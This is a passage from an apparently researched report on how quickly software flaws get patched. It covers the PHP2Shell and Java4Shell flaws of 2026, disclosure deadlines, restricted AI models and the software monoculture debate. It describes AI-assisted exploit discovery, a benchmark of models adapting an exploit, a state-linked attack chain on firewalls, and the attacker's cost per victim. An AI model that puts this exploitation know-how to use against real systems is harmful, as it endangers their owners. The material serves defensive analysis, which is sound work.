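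S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

so a half-life of ten days leaves half of the systems unpatched after ten days and a quarter after 20. But most populations include some owners who patch quickly and others who never do. If a share f patches with a half-life of h days and the rest never patch, the curve becomes

S(t) = f × 2^(−t/h) + (1 − f)

Suppose half the owners patch with a half-life of one day and the other half never patch. After one day, 75 per cent of systems are unpatched. An analyst who assumes a single half-life would calculate it as 2.4 days from that figure and expect 2 per cent of systems to be unpatched after two weeks, when the true share would be 50 per cent.

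Patching of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, followed a curve of this kind in 2014. Durumeric, Li and colleagues found in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that two days after the announcement, 11 per cent of the popular websites that offered encrypted connections were still vulnerable. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3 per cent remained vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. When the researchers contacted the owners of vulnerable machines, patching rose by nearly half, so some owners who had seemed likely never to patch only needed a reminder.

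### How quickly websites installed the PHP fix

The internet-data company IPinfo measured how quickly sites installed the fix for PHP2Shell. It scanned the same addresses every day for two weeks and recorded the PHP version that each web server reported. The main sample contained 87,865 live sites on PHP 8.2 to 8.5 that did not show a fixed version on 22 October, the day after the release, so it leaves out the owners who updated fastest. A separate sample covered older versions.

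| Group | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on five managed hosting networks | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Sites on owner-run servers at four cloud providers | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Main sample without these two groups | Not reported | 39.3% |
| Whole main sample | Not reported | 49% |
| 265,141 sites on PHP 5.4 to 8.1 | Not reported | 2.8% |

On the five managed networks, which belong to GoDaddy and three other companies, the host updates PHP for the site owner. At the cloud providers (Amazon, DigitalOcean, Oracle and Contabo), whoever rents the server has to install the update. All four ended between 21 and 24 per cent, so the choice of cloud provider made little difference. IPinfo selected the managed networks, and other hosting companies may be slower.

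The figure also varied widely between networks, and a few big hosting companies raised it to 49 per cent for the whole sample. Among the 395 networks with at least 20 sites, the median was 32 per cent.

On the cloud servers, sites that were already behind on updates were less likely to have the fix. About two thirds of the sites were at least four PHP releases behind on 22 October, and only 16 to 18 per cent of those had the fix two weeks later. The overall figure was 22.7 per cent, which implies that about a third of the more current sites had it.

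The cloud servers also show that a single half-life can fit the data badly. Patching 12.5 per cent of sites in two days corresponds to a half-life of about ten days, which would leave 39 per cent unpatched after two weeks, but 77 per cent still showed an unfixed version. From day 2 to day 14, the half-life was about 67 days.

All these shares are minimums, because some hosts and Linux distributors install a fix without changing the version number the server reports. This should matter little for the cloud servers, because IPinfo left out versions with a distributor's label, only 2 per cent of the cloud sites ran Ubuntu's standard version, and Amazon Linux and the Red Hat family shipped the fix under new version numbers.

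Many sites running older versions of PHP may have fixes that their version number doesn't show. The official source patch for PHP 7.4 to 8.1 keeps the old number, GoDaddy says it patched every version without changing the number, and OVHcloud and Webglobe wrote fixes for versions that the PHP project had abandoned. The 2.8 per cent therefore covers only the sites that moved to a fixed version number. This uncertainty affects a large part of the web, since Lupa.cz cites an analysis of about 2.6 million PHP services in which 73.5 per cent ran version 8.1 or older.

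### The race between attack and repair

The share of systems that attackers compromise depends on how hard they attack while systems are still unpatched. Let a(t) be the attack rate on day t, meaning the chance per day that attackers break into a system that is still vulnerable and not yet compromised. If patching and attacks are independent, the share compromised is

C = ∫ a(t) × S(t) × e^(−A(t)) dt

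where A(t) is the attack rate added up from the release of the fix to day t. The exponential term removes systems that attackers have already compromised. When attacks are rare, it stays close to 1, and C is simply the attack rate weighted by the survival curve. In an attack as fast as Slammer, S hardly changes while the attack lasts, so only its value on that day matters.

By IPinfo's figures, up to 4.4 per cent of the managed sites and 87.5 per cent of the cloud sites were still unpatched on day 2, and up to 3.6 and 77.3 per cent on day 14. An attacker whose reliable exploit was ready on day 14 instead of day 2 would lose only about 12 per cent of the cloud targets. If attackers had the exploit on day 2 and broke into 5 per cent of the remaining vulnerable sites each day, they would have compromised about 37 per cent of the cloud sites and 2 per cent of the managed ones by day 14.

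The 5 per cent figure is invented. Real attacks on PHP were much less reliable because attackers had to adapt the exploit to each target. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that confirmed break-ins were far rarer than attempts. The comparison between the groups depends more on who installs the updates than on the attack rate.

If AI shortens the time to build an exploit from two weeks to two days, about the same systems will be exposed, because well-managed sites are already safe within two days and most others are still vulnerable weeks later. A cut from two days to a few hours would matter much more, because even good hosts need a few hours to test and install a fix. If attackers have an exploit before the fix comes out, as someone apparently did for PHP, every affected system is exposed.

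### Filtering attacks and taking systems offline

Owners can temporarily protect a vulnerable system without patching it. A Microsoft vice-president, quoted in Help Net Security's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), recommends network controls as a layer of defence until patching is complete. OVHcloud configured its web filter to recognise likely PHP attacks before the official fix existed. At first the filter only recorded suspicious requests, because legitimate sites use the same form field to show upload progress, and blocking the field could have broken those sites. In the formula, a filter lowers a(t) while S(t) stays high, so its benefit lasts only until attackers find a way round it.

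Disconnecting a system from the internet is a more certain protection than updating it, but the owner loses the use of it. In October 2026 attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets. IPinfo counted 1,324 Danfoss refrigeration dashboards on the public internet in France just before the attacks and 131 a month later. The owners had disconnected the dashboards instead of updating them. After researchers published six flaws in newer Danfoss controllers in November, the count fell only slightly, to 125.

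Google announced that from 27 October Chrome would stop trusting a root certificate that many American universities relied on. Within a week, the number of university addresses still using it fell from 568 to 57, out of the 643 that IPinfo checked. In the two weeks after the November fixes for Java and Ruby, the number of exposed servers fell by only 4 per cent and under 2 per cent respectively. A scan cannot detect which Java or Ruby version a server runs, so these figures show only that few owners took servers offline. In IPinfo's cases, owners acted quickly when an attack had already happened or when their own service was about to fail.

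### Shorter deadlines

Researchers who find flaws can press vendors to fix them faster by publishing the details sooner. Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users a further 30 days to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

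Silvanovich's reasons are that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw while it is still secret, and that AI can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of security. Some vendors replied that a sudden change could reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that companies would fix flaws with a deadline before more serious ones, or stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. Project Zero responded by lowering the limit in steps.

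Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets similar limits for reports from January 2027, with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. It aims for seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. IPinfo's data modestly support that wait, since about 10 per cent of the cloud sites in its sample installed the PHP fix between day 2 and day 14. But the wait helps those sites only if attackers cannot build the exploit from the patch alone.

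The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will "burn out and give up". The Glasswing totals make this a serious objection to shorter deadlines. If maintainers receive 21 flaws a day and patch three, a shorter deadline mostly makes more flaws public without a fix. Deadlines make more sense for large vendors, which can hire more people.

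Some governments set deadlines for owners as well. India's computer emergency team expects organisations to take no more than 12 hours to patch internet-facing flaws that attackers are exploiting. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners told Infosecurity Magazine that time zones and approval procedures make such deadlines hard for global companies to meet, and that the deadlines may encourage rushed fixes.

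### Giving defenders the best models first

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to let defenders fix important software before attackers had a similar model. In May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. The restriction works only if it gives defenders enough time to write and install the fixes, and the low share of Glasswing flaws that have been patched suggests that the time is often too short. When Anthropic extended Glasswing, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

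Schneier doubts that the restriction protects much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others judge. The UK AI Security Institute did find Mythos better than earlier models, but more in tests of simulated attacks than in tests of finding flaws.

Sharing findings with more defenders also raises the risk of leaks. Both the PHP and the Java flaws leaked before their planned announcements, forcing early releases, although no evidence connects those leaks to Glasswing. But keeping findings secret leaves organisations outside the programme unable to prepare. Financial regulators pressed for wider sharing, and Anthropic later let partners pass on their findings, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the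 programme*.

The head start will also shrink as developers release better open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hacktron tested how well different models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. The leading commercial models did it in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects this gap to narrow. Restricted access can therefore delay attackers but not stop them, and the delay helps most with flaws that defenders can fix quickly.

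### When updates fail together

Automatic updates are the surest way to lower S(t), but they give every machine the same new code at almost the same time. If that code is faulty, the damage is widespread, as happened with CrowdStrike's defective update in July 2024. A Microsoft security update in April 2026 could make Windows servers that manage a company's logins restart repeatedly. According to Hackaday, officials and experts suspect that rushed patches caused a series of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces in late 2026.

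Installing an update in stages limits the harm from faults that appear early, but it can miss those that appear later. Hackaday traces the worldwide Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November to a fix from July that had run for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft had tested it on smaller machines than some of those that later ran it. When traffic rose while part of the system was offline, servers failed one after another until more than 80 per cent had stopped responding.

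How long an owner should wait to install an update depends on the attack rate. Suppose that an update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a machine, that a day's wait would reveal the fault, and that a broken machine does as much harm as a compromised one. If attackers compromise one unpatched machine in 10,000 each day, waiting a day is a tenth as risky as installing immediately. If they compromise 5 per cent a day, waiting is 50 times as risky. These averages are incomplete when many owners use the same product, because a faulty update can break all their machines at the same time.

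Attackers can also use update systems to reach machines when nobody maintains those systems. Help Net Security describes an abandoned program from 2014 that was still checking for updates on 2.5 million Windows devices and 300,000 Macs. Several of the internet domains it contacted were unregistered, so anyone could have registered them and sent malicious code to all those machines without exploiting a flaw in any of them.

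## The PHP and Java flaws of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, researchers working with AI announced serious flaws in PHP and Java, two of the most widely used programming languages. Governments issued urgent warnings both times, because an attacker who could reliably exploit the flaws in either language might have broken into thousands of organisations within days. The PHP flaws led to far fewer confirmed break-ins than the warnings suggested, and early reports on the Java flaw described none, though specialists still disagree about why.

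### A weakness known since 2024

The two PHP2Shell flaws are in the PHP engine, the program that runs PHP code. In the memory-limit flaw, PHP runs out of memory during a request and leaves behind half-built data, which it later treats as complete. In the fatal-error flaw, PHP keeps using memory it has already released. Either flaw can let an outsider run commands on the server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) notes that a site can be vulnerable even if its own code has no mistakes.

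In 2024, a PHP developer noticed the underlying cause of the memory-limit flaw while fixing a problem reported by the security company Quarkslab. Quarkslab had spent two months auditing PHP's source code, but a tight budget limited the audit to the most critical parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

Nobody had a concrete way to attack the weakness, so the developers dealt with clearer problems first. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), which summarises the project's own account, adds that every proposed repair had drawbacks, which could include breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash, or forcing the makers of PHP extensions to change their code. The developers could not agree on a repair, and the work stalled. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, has one full-time employee and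 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP at the foundation's request, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later its researcher Ryan Austin reported that the weakness from 2024 allowed remote code execution. OpenAI reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, reported another way to attack PHP on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September.

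The PHP project then made the repair its top priority but still needed ten weeks, partly because it had to make major changes to the engine. From July it also published 15 other CVEs or related entries and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

### How much the AI did

Reports disagree about who found the flaws. OpenAI says Calif was first, its own researchers followed on the same day, and Wiz found an additional flaw. DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu* credits Calif with one flaw and Wiz with finding both independently. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* credits Austin with the whole discovery. Some of the disagreement probably arises because one underlying cause can allow several kinds of attack, and a reporter may call any of them a flaw.

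Accounts also differ on how much the AI contributed. Tom's Hardware wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the flaws, although a person had found the cause of one of them two years earlier. Daniel Card, a security consultant, says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human chose where the AI should look and built on a similar bug from 2004. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell: AI made old PHP bugs exploitable*, which relays reporting by WIRED, attributes Calif's exploits to both AI tools and human expertise. Austin warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

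The evidence for AI's contribution is stronger for the exploits than for the discovery. PHP's developers had considered the weakness too complex to exploit, yet Calif had an exploit within two weeks of starting its audit. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Wiz estimates that one researcher did in a week what would once have taken a team of specialists several months, according to Clubic's *Ces failles critiques de PHP dormaient depuis des années* (2026), but no team of specialists without AI made a comparable attempt in 2024.

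Three teams found ways to exploit PHP within six weeks, which suggests that attackers with similar models could have found them too. But the teams were not independent, because Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, and Calif and Wiz used the same OpenAI model.

### The leaks

The PHP project planned to release its fixes on 22 October. The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
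|---|---|
| 17 October | An attacker tries to exploit PHP2Shell on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit at work |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest proof of concept that Amazon found appears |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes packages that contain the fix |
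| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases its fixes, a day early |
| 23–24 October | Attackers break into Palo Alto Networks firewalls |
| 24 October | A researcher sees attackers run commands on his decoy servers |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws |

The attempt of 17 October came through a commercial service that hides users' addresses. Amazon said it did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw (Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*). Someone may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it independently. Clubic's *PHP2Shell : des pirates ont réussi à exploiter les failles critiques de PHP* reports that the tools seemed unable to succeed.

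Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the fix in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the PHP Foundation's complaint that Chainguard published the fix more than six hours early, which let attackers study it before most owners could install it. Pentest-Tools.com's *PHP2Shell* dates the first scanning for the flaws to 5.5 hours before the official release. That was less than an hour after Chainguard's packages appeared, but the timing does not prove a link, because the video and at least one proof of concept were already public.

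PHP2Shell's time to exploit, measured from the release of the fix, depends on what counts as exploitation. A failed attempt came four days before the release, the first known break-in came two days after it, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue five days after it.

### How many servers were exposed

Censys published a running count of PHP services that reported a vulnerable version. By the morning of 26 October it had seen about 42.3 million, of which 9.9 million (23 per cent) had visibly moved to a fixed version in five days and 32.4 million had not, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell: Altlasten bremsen Patches* (2026). The pace of fixes had already dropped from an average of 2 million services a day to 346,000 in the previous 24 hours.

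Most of the remaining services had no ready-made update. About 24 million of the 43 million services that revealed their version ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the PHP project offered at most a source-code fix. Among services on supported versions, 11 million (56 per cent) had the fix and 8.8 million did not. The fixed share ranged from about half for PHP 8.2 and 8.3 to 75 per cent for 8.5, the newest version.

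A further 58.4 million services, 57 per cent of all those Censys found, did not show their version. If they were vulnerable as often as those that did, they would add about 44 million to the total. They may have been vulnerable less often, since owners who hide the version may also update more carefully. But many administrators switched off version reporting only after the announcement, and doing so does not fix the software. The count of services with a visible version is too high because, like IPinfo's, it includes services that were fixed without a change to the version number.

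Other organisations arrived at very different totals:

- VirusTotal, a Google malware-analysis service, counted 5.1 million hosts with PHP, of which 3.8 million had at least one open port that an attacker could use, according to Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026).
- Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, gives over 22.6 million potentially affected instances.
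- Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cites Censys data from November for over 50 million exposed servers, more than half of them still unpatched.

As in the web surveys, the units differ, since one machine can run many services. Cybernews' "servers" are probably the services that Censys counts.

None of these totals counts the servers exposed to a particular exploit, because exposure also depends on how a server runs PHP, which its version number does not show. The PHP project's advisory, in its *News Archive* (2026), rates the risk highest for mod_php, which runs PHP inside the Apache web server. There, an attack can succeed before any of the website's own code runs. The risk is harder to assess for PHP-FPM, which runs PHP in separate processes. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* lists a proven exploit for the fatal-error flaw on PHP-FPM but no complete one for the memory-limit flaw,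 whereas @IT reports that researchers had confirmed one that works through the application's code. For two less common setups, FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed, Hacktron only suspects, from reading the source code, that an exploit is possible.

### Scans, attempts and break-ins

A scan checks whether a server runs PHP or an affected version. An attempt sends a request meant to exploit the flaw. In a break-in, the attacker obtains data or runs commands. Early reports included a huge number of attempts but hardly any break-ins.

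Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by that night. As of 23 October, security companies had mainly seen scans and attempts to install malware and had not confirmed any successful attacks, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*.

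Many attempts could never have worked. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that a large share of the published proof-of-concept code was "clearly AI-generated" by people who lacked the expertise to make it work. One attacker with a broken script can send a million requests, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the number of victims.

The first public evidence of successful attacks came from Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity. On 24 October he found that attackers had run commands 35 times on three of his decoy servers. They first extracted about 800 kilobytes of the server's memory, then used the information in it to take control. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that Marcus Hutchins confirmed the finding. Karimi had made the decoys easy to attack, for example by limiting Apache to a single working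 process, so his result shows that the exploit can work, but not that it would work on a typical website.

### Break-ins through Palo Alto firewalls

The best-documented break-ins were on firewalls. Palo Alto's firewalls contain a copy of PHP, which runs their management web page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that the security company Dream traced a campaign of 23 and 24 October to suspected Chinese state hackers.

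| Stage of the campaign | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found on the public internet | About 19,000 |
| Selected for attack | 240 |
| Taken over | 24 |
| Used for further access to the owner's network | 2 |

The attackers selected targets by country and software version. They had studied Palo Alto's software in a laboratory and adjusted their exploit to nine versions of it. They combined PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw known since May, to gain full control in under 15 minutes. Their program attacked five firewalls at a time and spent at most 30 minutes on each, so it could work through all 240 within a day.

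The two firewalls that the attackers made further use of belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. From there they took over a 25th machine, a server that managed all the organisation's firewalls, and reached the system that stores its employees' accounts. Dream could not determine whether the attackers had also created their own accounts or stolen the login system's keys.

Palo Alto's research team confirmed the campaign and put the affected devices at about 0.02 per cent of the company's installed base. That share would match the 240 targets if the installed base is about 1.2 million. It cannot refer to all 19,000 exposed firewalls, because that would imply 95 million in use. If the installed base is about 1.2 million, only 1.6 per cent of Palo Alto's firewalls were reachable from the internet, and most owners had protected themselves by not exposing the management page.

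The owners of the firewalls that the attackers targeted had no patch to install. Zorz (2026) reported in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* that on 22 October every version of the firewall software was vulnerable and Palo Alto had no fix. Four days later, only some releases of versions 10.2, 11.1 and 11.2 had fixes, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026), while the attackers had targeted 12.1 and 12.2. The last fixes were due on 30 October, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* (2026). For these firewall owners, PHP2Shell was still in effect a zero-day, although it was an n-day for anyone running a website on a supported version of PHP.

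The 19,000 firewalls were few compared with the 42 million PHP services, but they accounted for nearly all the confirmed victims. One reason is probably that firewalls with the same software release contain exactly the same build of PHP, with largely the same settings, so an exploit tuned to one has a good chance of working on another. Websites on the same PHP version can differ in the build, the web server, the memory limit and the software in front of them.

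Check Point, another firewall maker, reported attacks on its security gateways from 30 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The attackers installed backdoors and used destructive tools against servers that host virtual machines. Attacks on Palo Alto firewalls were still under way, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Attackers chain two flaws against exposed Palo Alto firewall management interfaces* (2026), an AI-drafted summary, dated 26 November, of a report by the news site BleepingComputer.

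### Was the threat overblown?

Three weeks after the fix, several specialists told ITPro that the danger had been exaggerated. They said the attack is difficult because it requires information about the memory of the target's particular PHP build, which an outsider can seldom get without crashing the program. Beek argued that the headline numbers "measured the wrong thing", since counts of exposed servers and attempted attacks don't measure how many machines attackers compromised. Arghire reported that by 30 October attackers had not compromised any sites running WordPress, the best-known software that runs on PHP.

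The opposing view is that defenders prevented something much worse. Cloudflare had filters in place about nine hours before the announcement, even for non-paying customers. Organisations that could not patch their systems disconnected them, as the UK's NCSC advised. Australia's cyber security agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. Thirty-two British government services went offline, as did Dutch government services, FRED (the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis) and parts of Wikipedia.

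Patching alone cannot explain why there were so few break-ins. On 26 October, 32 million services still showed a vulnerable version. Even if many of them had fixes that their version number did not show, an attacker with a reliable exploit would have had plenty of targets. Most of these servers also stayed online. Filters may have protected many of them, but it is hard to know how many break-ins they prevented, because they block broken exploits along with working ones. The difficulty of adapting the exploit is therefore the best explanation for the first few weeks.

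This supports the critics only in part. Defenders had to decide on 21 October, when they could not know how long a reliable exploit would take to build. By 23 October VulnCheck had one that combined both flaws and got past a standard memory defence, and the firewall attackers had their own the same day. Fewer shutdowns would have been reasonable if owners had known that ordinary websites were much harder to attack than the reports suggested. As Card told ITPro, poor information left people unable to judge their own risk.

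The shutdowns also caused losses. Many unrelated organisations interrupted their services on the same day because they all ran PHP. A shared flaw can therefore cause correlated losses before anyone exploits it, and a count of break-ins does not include those losses.

Some thefts may still be undetected. An attacker can extract passwords, access keys and login tokens from a server's memory without running a command on it. If a criminal logs in months later with a stolen password, investigators may never connect the break-in to PHP. Howard Hughes of the security company LRQA recommends treating any server that was exposed before it was patched as potentially compromised. But extracting memory is a difficult part of the exploit, and broken attack code does not achieve it, so the millions of attempts are not evidence of undetected theft on a large scale.

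After PHP2Shell, the PHP project fixed 18 more flaws on 19 November, seven of them critical, although all of them require unusual settings or setups. The security company Depthfirst found one of the critical flaws with AI models tuned for security work.

### Java4Shell

TechRadar's *Java hit by major security flaw* recounts how Calif's researcher Quang Luong turned to Java after PHP2Shell. He directed OpenAI's coding agent Codex at the more complicated parts of OpenJDK, the open-source code that most versions of Java are based on. Most of its early findings were useless, but after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting it pointed out an error in the code that decodes Base64, a common way to write binary data as text. Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports Calif's figures of about an hour to find the flaw, two more to build the first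 working exploit, and less than $200 in AI costs.

According to ITPro's *Java4Shell*, Calif used GPT-6 Cyber, the restricted model that OpenAI also used on the Linux kernel. The $200 leaves out Luong's salary and, more importantly, the skill he needed to choose promising code and recognise a real flaw among the useless findings. It also leaves out the cost of any earlier searches that found nothing.

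Calif published the flaw on 17 November, again after some information had leaked, and Oracle released a fix the same day. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use Java, but far fewer of their systems are vulnerable. Hacktron's *Java4Shell* lists three conditions for a system to be vulnerable. It must run an affected version of Java, mostly 17 or newer. Its processor must support the set of fast instructions that the faulty code uses. And the application must decode Base64 text from the attacker.

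The version condition protects many old systems, because standard versions of Java 8 and 11 do not have the flaw. PHP2Shell, by contrast, affects even very old versions of PHP. Many servers meet the processor condition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*, the affected chips include recent server models from Intel and AMD, which make up much of today's cloud capacity.

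Breaking into even a vulnerable system requires an exploit made for the particular product. Calif ran its own commands on six business products without logging in, including the project tracker Jira and the login service Keycloak, and on five more with an ordinary user account. Crashing Java is much easier. VulnCheck found it trivial and says repeated requests can keep a service down, according to Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026). An attacker who only wants to interrupt services could therefore hit more organisations with less work than one who wants to break in.

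The security company VulnCheck expects attackers to break in through a few specific products. Another security company, watchTowr, also does not expect indiscriminate attacks. Nobody had reported an attack by 18 November. *Java4Shell*, an undated notice from the hosting company ITLDC, also mentions no confirmed exploitation.

Ruby, another language for building websites, received a fix in November for a flaw known as Ruby2Shell. W3Techs found Ruby on about 7 per cent of websites, a tenth of PHP's share, so even a flaw in every copy of Ruby could affect far fewer sites than a similar flaw in PHP.

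### Whether AI makes the adaptation cheap

The difficulty of adapting an exploit to each target limited the damage from PHP2Shell and may do the same for Java4Shell. This protection weakens as the work gets cheaper. A comparison of commercial and open models by Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, shows what the work costs for PHP. Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a website running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The models could reach the target only by sending web requests, as an outside attacker would.

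| Model | Result | Time | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Failed | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed | Over 18 h | $120 |

The developers of the first two models check who uses them for security work and can ban users. GLM 5.3, the most successful of the three open models, built an exploit that worked on a local copy but not on the remote target. The test ran each model once against one target, so the ranking could change in a larger test, but the result is consistent with the shortage of working attacks on websites.

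In a less controlled test, Hacktron asked Mythos to attack a server set up as a public challenge, with the key to a Bitcoin account as the prize. The model started from Hacktron's collection of exploits for several PHP versions and had a complete exploit working on a nearly identical local copy in under two hours. It never succeeded against the challenge server, because so many other people were attacking it that PHP kept crashing. Another participant had already run code there. Large numbers of attackers may also interfere with each other on real targets, much as copies of Slammer competed for network capacity.

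Calif used the Java flaw to build exploits for eleven products. If each took two hours, like the first, and cost at most $200, all eleven would take 22 hours and cost at most $2,200. This is a guess, because the first product may have been the easiest. An attacker who started from the published details would not have to pay to find the flaw.

What matters to an attacker is the adaptation cost per victim:

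adaptation cost per victim = cost of adapting the exploit ÷ number of systems it compromises

Suppose that adapting an exploit costs $131. If the adapted exploit compromises 24 identical firewalls, as many as the Palo Alto campaign did, the attacker spends about $5.50 on each. If the target is a website with a unique setup, the attacker spends the whole $131 on one victim. An extortion gang could easily pay that for a promising company, but a million separate adaptations would cost $131 million. Cheap adaptation therefore endangers widely sold products and valuable individual targets long before it endangers every small website.

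Attackers also face limits other than money. Hacktron suggests that criminals have trouble turning most stolen data into cash, and that those who use commercial models for attacks risk leaving a trail. The Palo Alto attackers used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi in some way, but they also did extensive laboratory work, and it is unclear from Infosecurity Magazine's account how much of the exploit came from AI. So far, the evidence that AI makes adaptation cheap comes from researchers with access to the best models.

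Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, thinks Java4Shell's complexity gives administrators some time to update, and Calif is withholding its exploits for particular products in the meantime. He also expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years. Models that anyone can download failed at the adaptation in 2026 but could become capable of it in that time.

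## Whether varied software is safer than uniform software

Differences between servers slowed the PHP attackers in autumn 2026, while Palo Alto firewalls, which contained identical builds of PHP, accounted for most of the known victims. This seems to support the proposal that organisations should use a mix of products, so that no single flaw can expose them all. Security specialists have argued about the idea since 2003, partly because a mix is harder to maintain and gives attackers more products to search for flaws.

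### The case for variety

A software monoculture is a population of systems whose software is so similar that one exploit works against most of them. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft had created one. Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The Computer & Communications Industry Association published the report, having raised the same concern during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer then lost his job as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @Stake.

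Geer and colleagues argue that an attack can threaten a whole society either by hitting a unique and indispensable target, such as an airport's flight control, or by spreading from machine to machine without limit. A country can concentrate its experts on the few unique targets, but not on millions of ordinary computers. Worms such as Slammer spread easily among these computers because nearly all of them had the same flaws.

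Spare machines do not help against such a worm. A second identical server protects against a random breakdown, but an exploit that works on the first also works on the second. Using varied software has been compared to growing more than one crop so that a single blight cannot destroy the whole harvest.

The report recommends that governments forbid any operating system from exceeding 50 per cent of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. It also recommends requiring Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that customers could switch more easily. The report overstates the benefit of the 50 per cent limit when it claims that the limit would remove the monoculture risk. Two systems with half the market each would give a concentration index of 0.5, and one flaw could still expose half of an industry.

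Part of the report's case is about the quality of Microsoft's code. It estimates that Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, assumes that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and concludes that Windows would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. Even if that were right, a better-written system with the same market share would still be a monoculture.

### The case for uniformity

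In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, the computer scientists Birman and Schneider (2009) reply that the usual warning about monocultures is misleading because it ignores how attackers react. They had earlier organised a workshop on a US Air Force plan to run almost identical software on all new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the workshop's findings, which distinguish three types of attack.

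| Type of attack | What the attacker takes advantage of | Effect of variety on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Higher, because experts cannot check every setup |
| Technology attack | A flaw in the software itself | Lower, because one exploit works on fewer machines |
| Trust attack | The trust between machines on the same network | Higher, because breaking into the weakest machine opens the way to the others |

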